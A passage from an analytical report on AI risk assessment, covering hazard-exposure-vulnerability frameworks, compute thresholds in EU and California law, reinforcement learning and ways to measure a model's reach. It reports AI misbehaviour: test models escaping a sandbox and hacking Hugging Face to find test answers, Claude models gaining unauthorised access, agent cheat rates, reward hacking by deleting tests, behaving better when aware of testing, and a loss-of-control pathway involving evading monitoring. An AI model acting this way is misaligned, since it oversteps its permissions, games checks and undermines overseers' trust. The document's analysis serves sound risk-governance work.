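The recommender example is a problem for any rule based only on how powerful a system is. The hazard examples separate hazard from the other two factors less clearly. Zanotti and colleagues think the hazard makes a traffic system high-risk whatever the exposure and vulnerability, but a traffic system running in a simulator can't hurt anyone. Saying that a system "manages road traffic" already implies that drivers are exposed to it, just as "predicts reoffending" implies defendants who may have little power to challenge a score. Naming a use often specifies part of the exposure and vulnerability, which helps explain how the EU AI Act can list high-risk systems by their uses.

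A general-purpose model has no single use from which to determine hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Before release, its developer can foresee that someone will try to make it write malicious software, but has little basis for saying how often people will try, whom this will affect or how well prepared those affected will be. Zanotti and colleagues call this severe uncertainty.

### Legal values as the thing exposed

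Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the AI Act ties its risk categories too closely to fields of use. They would judge each system in a realistic scenario, so the same system might pose minimal risk in one setting and unacceptable risk in another. They build the scenarios using the climate framework of Simpson and colleagues, in which the response to a risk is a fourth factor alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

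Biased data, opaque models and mistakes in coding or supervision drive the hazard. Vulnerability depends on a person's age, income, health, education, gender and ethnicity, and several of these can combine in one person. The response factor consists of existing safeguards, such as the EU's data protection law. An analyst can estimate the risk without these safeguards (the intrinsic risk) and with them (the net risk).

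Exposure is the factor they treat most differently from a flood map. They include values and rights among the things that can be exposed, along with property and the environment. They read the Act as mainly concerned with fundamental rights and values such as health, privacy, equality and education. This broader definition suits a law meant partly to protect rights, and it includes harms that a count of injuries would miss, such as a school system turning away qualified applicants.

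Once values are exposed, somebody has to weigh them against each other. Novelli and colleagues adapt a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

concrete weight = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

I is how far the rules for a risk category interfere with the value that the system serves. C is the importance of protecting the competing value in this scenario. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. I is 1, 2, 4 or 16 for the four risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable, and C uses the same scale, from light to major. The suggested range for a proportionate result is 1 to 4.

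Suppose the hospital's model improves patients' health by speeding up their care but endangers their privacy, and that the two values have equal general weight. Placing the model in the high-risk category scores 4 for interference. If the need to protect privacy is severe, which also scores 4, the result is 1 and the category is acceptable. If the need is major, the result is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, and the rules are too weak. If the need is light, the result is 4, which is acceptable, but so are the results for the limited-risk and minimal-risk categories, 2 and 1. The formula then doesn't determine which of these three of the four categories to use. Alexy's test also favors the less intrusive of two equally suitable measures, which might decide between them, but someone would first have to judge whether they were equally suitable.

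A separate response factor makes it easy to double-count. Novelli and colleagues treat a lack of control bodies as a source of vulnerability and the presence of institutional safeguards as a response, so an analyst could lower the risk estimate twice for the same regulator. Similarly, biased data raises the hazard, and a rule on data quality is a response. If the rule works, the data is already less biased, and an analyst who also counts the rule as a response would count its effect twice.

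### One model under the three schemes

All three groups would probably agree that the hospital model's wrong doses are part of the hazard and that newborn patients are more vulnerable than adults. They would disagree about the features in the table. None of them has classified this model, so the table's entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Feature of the hospital's model | Hendrycks and Mazeika | Zanotti and colleagues | Novelli and colleagues |
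|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden in a patient's file can trick it into placing a false order | Vulnerability, of the AI system | Hazard | Hazard |
| A hospital program flags unusual orders before a nurse acts on them | Lower exposure | Lower vulnerability | Response |
| It handles confidential records | Patients and data systems are exposed | Patients and their data are exposed | The right to privacy is exposed |
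| Staff can go back to paper orders within an hour | Ability to cope | Lower vulnerability | Response |

Each scheme puts the program that flags unusual orders under a different heading. An analyst who took the exposure estimate from one scheme and the vulnerability estimate from another could therefore count the program twice or leave it out.

Other recent work counts exposure as part of vulnerability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. Exposure here is how far an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it, and sensitivity is how much the organisation would suffer if the hazard materialised. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results, the experts gave lower ratings to sectors that use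 less AI, such as accommodation and food services. The low rating for accommodation might mean that hotels could withstand an AI failure, or only that they don't use much AI yet. In the second case, the rating will be out of date once hotels start using AI agents for bookings. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) also counts the reach of a company's products under vulnerability, on the grounds that wider use increases society's exposure.

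### A convention and its reasons

From here on, each feature has one place:

- Hazard covers a model's capability, its propensity to behave harmfully, and the malicious users it would help.
- Exposure covers the model's reach, its permissions and its connections to other systems, which together determine the people and things it could harm.
- Vulnerability covers the state of the defences around those people and things, and their ability to recover.

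Dividing the features this way helps partly because different people hold the evidence for each factor. A developer can test what a model does. The companies that offer it to customers know how many people use it and what they have connected it to. A hospital knows whether it has a pharmacist on duty and working backups, and the developer usually doesn't. The division also shows who can act on each factor. For example, a developer can retrain a model but can't install a hospital's software updates.

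Malicious users are part of the hazard, even though they are not a feature of the model, because the likelihood of a harmful event depends on whether anyone wants to cause it. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. So nobody can measure the whole hazard by testing a model in a laboratory. If a war begins and a hostile government starts looking for ways into power stations, the hazard from a model that could help it rises, even though the developer has changed nothing.

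Rights are not listed separately under exposure. When a model leaks medical records, the patients are exposed, and the breach of their privacy is the harm. An analyst can then count the patients without counting the same leak again for their right to privacy. Novelli and colleagues' concern with rights is still covered, because a harm pathway can end in a violated right as well as in an injury or a financial loss.

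A response usually works by changing another factor, so this section does not treat response as a separate factor either. For example, fixing software lowers vulnerability, and disconnecting a model lowers exposure. Estimating risk with and without a safeguard, as Novelli and colleagues propose, is still useful because safeguards can fail.

The convention fits the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models fairly well. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for instance through the tools it can use, so they mostly belong to exposure. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities. Both count as hazard here,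 so those frameworks mostly cover one of the three factors.

### Three hard cases

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon. These refusals count under hazard because they change the model's output and leave people's own defences as they were. Suppose people ask a model for help with break-ins 1,000 times a month. If it refuses 99% of the time, it helps 10 times. If a trick for getting round the refusals spreads and the refusal rate drops to 60%, it helps 400 times, even though locks and alarms are as good as before.

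The same reasoning applies to a filter that the provider runs on the model's answers before users see them. A safeguard that acts after the answer has left the provider's service counts under vulnerability. Examples are the pharmacist's check of an order and a DNA manufacturer's screening of customers' requests for dangerous sequences. DNA screening belongs here because the security formula defines vulnerability as the chance that an attack gets through, though one could argue that screening reduces the hazard, since it may stop a weapon from ever existing. Screening also works against people who have never used AI, so it makes little sense to credit it to a model.

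Publicly releasing a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, affects all three factors. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and people who know how can train away its refusals. This raises the hazard because malicious users no longer need the developer's permission. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that powerful AI could spread by copying and pasting, and that a single malevolent person might be enough to do great harm. Exposure rises as companies build the model into more products. Release increases vulnerability by making recovery harder, since the developer can't recall the copies after something goes wrong. It can also reduce vulnerability, because defenders can study the model and adapt it to their own systems.

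Malicious users' access to a model counts as hazard, because exposure concerns the potential victims. When someone downloads a model to attack a bank, for example, the people exposed are the bank's customers. Labelling a model's release simply as "more exposure" would therefore miss most of what the release changes.

The hardest case is a model that helps defenders as much as attackers. If a model finds flaws in software, criminals can use it to exploit them and companies can use it to fix them. The same capability then raises the hazard and lowers vulnerability, and the analyst has to record both effects. Suppose attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on a group of companies and 40% succeed, for 8 break-ins. With a new model they make 50 attempts, but the companies use the same model to repair their software, so the success rate falls to 10% and break-ins fall to 5. Attempts on a group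 of hospitals also rise from 20 to 50 a year, but the hospitals are slow to install repairs, so the attackers' success rate stays at 40% and break-ins rise from 8 to 20.

The model has made the companies safer and the hospitals less safe, and the total number of break-ins has risen from 16 to 25. With different numbers, the total could easily have fallen while the hospitals were still worse off. Hendrycks and Mazeika try to help defenders more than attackers by favouring clearly defensive research, such as programs that detect malicious software, over automated tools for probing systems. That is sensible where the two can be separated, but a general-purpose model that reads code well enough to repair it will often also be able to find flaws an attacker could exploit.

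### Why each harm pathway needs its own estimate

A harm pathway is one causal chain from a model to a specified harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) draws on Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A pathway supplies the scenario. Without one, it isn't clear what exposure and the other factors refer to. For example, the number of people who use a chatbot is a reasonable first estimate of exposure if the harm is bad advice, but it is nearly irrelevant if the harm is an epidemic, which could infect people who don't use the chatbot.

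Defences are also specific to particular threats. A city with excellent backups may have few hospital beds, so it could recover quickly from a software attack but badly from an outbreak. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* describes resilience as always being resilience to a given threat. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise treats capabilities as sources of risk and notes that the mix of factors behind a risk varies between threat scenarios.

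Averaging the factors across pathways can also produce a risk score higher than that of any actual pathway. Suppose an analyst scores a model's hazard and exposure from 0 to 10, and vulnerability is the same for every pathway. For attacks on software, the hazard is 9, but the exposure is 1 because few of the flawed systems are within reach. For harm to chatbot users, the hazard is 1 and the exposure is 9. Multiplying within each pathway gives 9 both times. If the analyst averages first, the hazard and the exposure are both 5 and the product is 25, nearly three times too high, because the averages combine the high hazard of software attacks with the high exposure of chatbot users.

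The table applies the convention to four pathways.

| Harm pathway | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws; how often the model helps with an attack; criminals and governments that would use it | Systems that run the flawed software and that an attacker can reach; the people who depend on them | How quickly owners install repairs; how well they contain a break-in; backups |
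| Help with biological weapons | Ability to guide someone through the difficult steps; how often it does so; groups that want such a weapon and lack the expertise | People whom the pathogen could infect, whether or not they use AI | Screening of DNA orders; detection of outbreaks; immunity, vaccines and hospital capacity |
| Harm to users of a mass-market chatbot | How often the model gives dangerous advice or encourages a delusion, usually with no malicious user involved | Number of users, how long they spend with it and what they ask about | Age, illness and isolation; whether anyone else checks the advice; access to help |
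| Loss of human control | Ability to plan, deceive and evade monitoring; propensity to pursue aims that nobody gave it | Permissions, connections and number of running copies; the systems they can alter and the people who rely on those systems | Ability to notice, shut the model down and restore what it changed; how far people can manage without it |

Three of these pathways correspond to risks that companies following the EU code must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The chatbot pathway overlaps with the fourth risk on the code's list, harmful manipulation, but is wider because a chatbot can hurt a lonely teenager without any attempt to manipulate them.

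The rows can also overlap. A model that escaped its developer's control might break into other computers to keep running, which would make the first pathway part of the last. An analyst who adds up the losses should count those from that break-in only once. No list of pathways for a general-purpose model will be complete, since people keep finding uses that its developer didn't foresee.

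## What training compute shows about the hazard, and what it misses

The hazard from an AI model depends on its capability, its propensity to behave harmfully and the number of people who would misuse it. Suppose 500 people a year ask a model for a program that breaks into computers. The model complies with 2% of the requests, and 30% of the programs it writes work, so it produces three working programs. A more capable model whose programs worked 60% of the time would produce six. The first model would produce 30 if it complied with 20% of the requests, or if ten times as many people asked.

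Training compute is fairly good evidence about the 30%, weak evidence about the 2% and almost no evidence about the 500. Even its evidence about capability has become less reliable since lawmakers chose their thresholds, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

### Scaling laws and better algorithms

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its training compute, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data:

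loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With this exponent, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The gains are small but regular, so a developer can forecast the loss of a very large training run from a few much smaller ones.

A scaling law holds for one recipe, meaning a particular architecture, training method and kind of data. A better recipe shifts the whole curve, and the developer then reaches the same loss with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate:

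compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ 6^t

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The compute it requires would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The estimate describes general ability, so the compute required for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

For comparison, Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year. If both rates held, models would improve as if compute were growing 24-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A fixed threshold captures only the fourfold growth in compute itself, so the models just below it become more capable each year while their developers' duties stay the same.

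### What reinforcement learning adds

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, which developers measure before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's pretraining losses, published in response to a similar release by OpenAI. It also gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table uses figures from a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

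| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses are comparable only within a company, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. At OpenAI, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores 12 points below o3, so a regulator who ranked these models by loss would have looked at GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

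Loss can also improve faster than capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Capability scores did not speed up as much, and researchers have not agreed on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

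These results concern the link between loss and capability, which is only one part of the chain from compute to risk. A compute threshold would completely miss the effect of reinforcement learning if regulators counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler propose. California also counts the operations used for reinforcement learning, but it gives them the same weight as pre-training operations, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds to contribute equally to capability.

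Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. Their reasons for leaving these improvements out of the count were fair in 2024, but a count of operations will miss a step that uses little compute and has a large effect.

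The timing of recent progress also suggests that reinforcement learning matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The research group notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of better data or larger runs.

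### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish, also a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some had used considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Developers usually keep these figures secret from competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside but thought they now mattered too much to policy to withhold.

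According to Kaplan, algorithms have improved so quickly that they account for most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute is a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its research. McCandlish added that AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms, so capability may grow faster still without much larger runs.

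The disclosure covers only "most" models. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 operations, with the smaller Opus models among those below that line. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations and lowered that guess after the announcement, which shows how little outsiders can infer from a model's price and performance. According to the discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, so the low totals do not come from leaving those stages out.

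Under California's law, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. If Nesov is right, the law still covers the strongest Claude models but misses the next strongest, which may have been the most capable models in the world a few months earlier. Anthropic has been calling for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026.

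### The Hugging Face intrusion

As an example of what the higher threshold misses, McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to IT之家's account of the announcement, relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside regulation.

The incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing. One model was already public and the other was unreleased. They were supposed to attack flaws that the testers had set for them. Instead, they found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, the software that connected their isolated test environment to the internet, and got out through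 it.

The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They obtained credentials, took over outsiders' computers and got into part of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. It reported that skilled human hackers could have used most of the same techniques, but that the models found weaknesses in its defences much faster than a person could have. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems through a badly configured test environment.

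In the Hugging Face case, highly capable models pursued a test score by means their developer did not want. There was no malicious user, and nobody asked the models to attack the company. Switching off the safety restrictions probably made this behavior more likely, but it did not change the models' training compute.

The compute threshold may not be why the law did not apply. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the intrusion to be below the law's reporting threshold. The Assembly's paper describes that threshold in terms of harm, with developers required to report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. If the state meant this threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report the intrusion even if it had trained both models with 10^27 operations.

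McCandlish's explanation could also be true, since an incident can fail both the compute test and the harm test. But developers keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and the harm test is enough to explain what happened. Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself have closed the gap, because the law would also need to cover serious incidents that happen to do little damage. Such incidents are no longer rare. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

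### How often a model misbehaves

The security company Gray Swan measures one kind of propensity directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates of the two Google models differ by a factor of about eight.

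Nobody could have predicted these gaps from training compute. Most of the compute figures are secret, but publishing them would not help much, because a model's habits depend on which behaviour its training rewarded. Suppose two developers train identical models to fix faulty software, using the same number of operations. Both reward the model when the repaired program passes a set of tests. One developer leaves the tests where the model can edit them, so the model sometimes earns its reward by deleting a test it can't pass, and training makes it more likely to do so again. The two models end up with the same training compute and similar skill, but one has learned to cheat by deleting tests.

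Large-scale reinforcement learning creates many opportunities for this kind of mistake. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify an oversight in even one of them. According to 机器之心, some of the misbehaviour Anthropic recently reported came from flawed environments. A rule that limited only pre-training could make the problem worse, because it would give developers a reason to start with a smaller model and put it through more reinforcement learning.

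There is some evidence that larger models behave better when the rest of their training is similar. Anthropic post-trained four models in the same period and scored their misbehaviour in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. The scores fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan suggests that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from the training meant to align it with its developer's intentions.

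The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere. If the pattern is real, though, more compute increases one part of the hazard, the capability to do harm, and reduces another, the propensity to do it. A regulator who knew only the compute could not tell which effect was larger. The added capability might well matter more for a harm that requires great skill, such as a novel attack on a power grid, while the lower propensity would probably matter more for one that takes little skill, such as bad advice to a lonely user.

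### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can also reduce a dangerous capability by choosing what the model learns from. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

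This does not count in Moonshot's favor under a compute threshold, because leaving out a small part of the training data barely changes the number of operations, and replacing it with other text need not change the number at all. The threshold would treat a developer that added cyberattack material the same as one that removed it.

But the result also supports the view that general capability is hard to separate from hazard. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test. The score rose by 48 points even with the material removed, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase. A model that understands software well can apparently work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. This supports keeping some measure of overall scale in a trigger, because careful choice of data reduces the hazard much less than progress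 in general ability raises it.

The reduction may also not last, because Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone with suitable hardware and a collection of cyberattack material can now try to train the missing skill back in, which would take far fewer operations than Moonshot used to train the model.

### The people who would misuse a model

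Heim and Koessler divide the threat from malicious actors into their number, their capacity and their willingness to use AI. Training compute is somewhat relevant to capacity, because more capable models are better at guiding beginners through difficult attacks that they want to carry out but otherwise couldn't. It is unrelated to how many people want to carry out such attacks.

More efficient algorithms affect who can build a powerful model. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million in 2024. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the same capability would cost about $1.9 million two years later, even if chips became no cheaper. A wealthy criminal group could afford that, although it would also need people with the skill to manage the run.

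But most people who misuse a model use one that someone else trained, so the developer's decisions about access matter more than the cost of training. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the security-focused system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the model from the general public and gave early access to selected companies and infrastructure organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. If Anthropic had published the weights, any criminal group with enough hardware could have used the model, even though its training compute would have been the same.

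### Hooker's criticism and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker anticipated much of this evidence in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that thresholds assume people can predict which capabilities appear at which scale, which nobody can do. A fixed number would therefore soon be out of date and probably fail to reduce risk.

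Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some relevant difficulties but misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They argued that a threshold used only to select models for closer study does not have to predict risk accurately. They accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other measures.

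Hooker was right that the 10^26 line would become obsolete. When President Biden's executive order introduced it in October 2023, no publicly known model had used that much compute. Three years later, models at the frontier were using less than that. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in October 2026, well below even the EU's line. Heim and Koessler were right that the change would be gradual, in the sense that there was no single breakthrough. But California will review its definition only once a year, and at that rate a threshold can be wrong by a factor of six before the next review.

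The defence of thresholds as a screening filter is stronger, though it deals better with false alarms than with missed dangers. If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, which should show that the model is harmless. If it misses a dangerous model, no tests follow, and nobody discovers the mistake until something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that a high threshold could miss risky models. The December disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 now misses models it should select, at least if the purpose is to examine models near the frontier. The defence is stronger for a threshold of 10^25, but how much stronger depends on how far below 10^26 the Claude models were, and Anthropic has not given exact figures.

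Hooker doubts that anyone can predict capabilities from compute. That doubt is right about specific dangerous skills and about comparisons between developers, but compute is still informative. Scaling laws still hold for a given training recipe, though the recipes have changed quickly. Heim and Koessler said that regulators should add other measures to the extent that compute became a worse proxy for risk. It has become a worse proxy, so by their standard regulators should add other measures now.

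### What compute still separates

Among the models one developer offers at a given time, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable. The cost of training also still rises in proportion to the number of operations, so a compute threshold still provides what Heim and Koessler call cost-tracking. It places the burden on organisations that can afford large runs and spares university groups and small companies. A revenue threshold can do this too, but it would miss a well-funded new laboratory that has no customers yet.

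Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 reports that developers need it to try out new algorithms, generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning. The efficient recipes behind the Claude models presumably came from many experiments, and the compute count for the final run includes none of them. An organisation's total supply of chips may therefore be a better sign of where the next dangerous capability will appear than the size of any one run.

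How much protection this gives is disputed. backslashN thought the December figures were very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a hidden project might need less compute than negotiators had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a hidden project would still need about 10^26 operations to match it, which would take tens of thousands of the best chips weeks or months and be hard to conceal.

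The margin is much wider for small models. At a sixfold annual gain, it would take about five years before a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what 10^26 achieves today, so a threshold can leave out most small general-purpose models for now without missing a frontier capability. A threshold works less well for specialised models. A model trained only on biological data might use little compute and still help someone design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they propose dealing with these partly through other rules.

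## Exposure: how far a model reaches, and how to measure it

A model's exposure is everyone and everything that its mistakes or misuse can reach. In the hospital, this includes the doctors and nurses who consult the model and the patients who receive the drugs it recommends, even if they never see the model. If the model can place orders itself, its exposure also includes the ordering system. Each of these can grow while the others stay the same. For example, the hospital could let the model place orders without adding any users. An analyst therefore needs separate measures for the people who use a model, the people and systems affected by others' use of it, and the systems it can act on directly.

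### People who use a model

User numbers are the easiest figures to find, at least for the largest services. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 speech that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to the marketing site WeRSM. Itdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reported the higher figure in February 2026. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry put the number at 1.2 billion, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

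User counts depend on the period measured. If 100 million people each open a chatbot once a month, spread evenly over four weeks, the service has 100 million monthly users but 25 million weekly users. User counts also don't measure how much each person uses the chatbot. Someone who asks for one recipe and someone who talks to it for five hours a day each count as one user, although the second person is far more exposed to bad advice.

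A harder problem for regulation is matching the users of a service to the training compute of the models behind it. A chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and difficult ones to a large model, and its provider may replace both within months. To estimate how many people each model reaches, a regulator would need to know how the provider divides traffic between them, which outsiders usually can't see.

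The computation spent on running a model partly reflects how heavily people use it. Running a transformer takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with six in training. Altman said in the same speech that OpenAI processed more than 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. If those models had 100 billion parameters on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, the API would have needed about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. At that rate, it would have reached the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations in just under six days.

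Models a tenth of that size would need a tenth of the computation to process the same tokens. A provider that switched to a more efficient model would therefore seem to reach fewer people even if it served just as many. Heavy users also distort the total. An agent that reads a million tokens overnight for one programmer adds as much computation as a thousand people who each exchange a thousand tokens with the same model.

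### People affected by someone else's use

According to CTV News, OpenAI said in 2026 that its models reached more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses. The business figure is a poor guide to how many people those businesses affect. An insurer with five million policyholders that uses a model to sort claims counts as one customer, and so does a freelance designer who uses it to write invoices. The insurer knows how many claims the model handled and how many people made them, but the developer may know only how many tokens the insurer bought.

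To measure exposure to a cyberattack, an analyst can count the computers that run the flawed software and accept connections from the internet. Even a perfect list of the model's customers would not help much, because the victims may never have used the model. Security companies that scan the internet can estimate the number of these computers without knowing anything about the model.

Models with published weights are even harder to track, because the developer doesn't run them and has no user accounts to count. Download totals from the sites that host the files are an unreliable substitute, because an automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, and a company may download it once and build it into an app for ten million people.

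### Systems a model can act on

An AI agent can change things without waiting for a person to read its answer. Itdaily reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year. That was equal to about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, so a regulator who looked only at the total number of users would barely have noticed Codex. But a coding agent can edit files and run programs, and some of its users maintain software that many other people depend on.

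The number of agents is therefore less informative than their permissions. One useful measure would be the share of agents that can alter critical systems, such as hospital records or the controls of a power station. If anyone has collected this information, the organisations that deploy the agents have it. The share should be reported with the total number of agents, because a company where one of ten agents can alter a critical system has a higher share than a company where 50 of 1,000 can, but far fewer such agents.

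Permissions can also understate what a model can reach. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no permission to access another company's servers. The model locked in the laboratory has low exposure only if it can't escape. Capability can therefore increase exposure as well as hazard.

| Measure | What it is meant to capture | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
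| Weekly or monthly users | People who use the model | The company that runs the service | Treats light and heavy use alike; one service may run several models |
| Computation spent on running the model | Amount of use | The company that runs the model; its cloud supplier | Falls when models become more efficient; a few heavy users can dominate |
| Business customers | People affected by others' use | The developer and companies that resell access | A freelancer and a national insurer each count once |
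| Downloads of open weights | Use outside the developer's control | Sites that host the files | Includes repeated downloads; misses copies passed on elsewhere |
| Share of agents with access to critical systems | Systems the model can act on | Organisations that deploy the agents | Depends on what counts as critical; omits access gained through flaws or stolen credentials |

### Does a more capable model reach further?

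Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models attract more users and heavier reliance. If so, a compute threshold already captures some exposure. The argument is plausible, because people choose between chatbots partly on quality, and a hospital is unlikely to let a model place drug orders while it still makes obvious mistakes. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by half between October 2025 and November 2026, while OpenAI's models improved considerably.

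But OpenAI has also made ChatGPT useful in ways that don't require a better model, such as connecting it to apps for design and grocery shopping. We can't tell from a rising total how much of the growth comes from these features and how much from capability, or whether a model trained with ten times the compute would attract more users.

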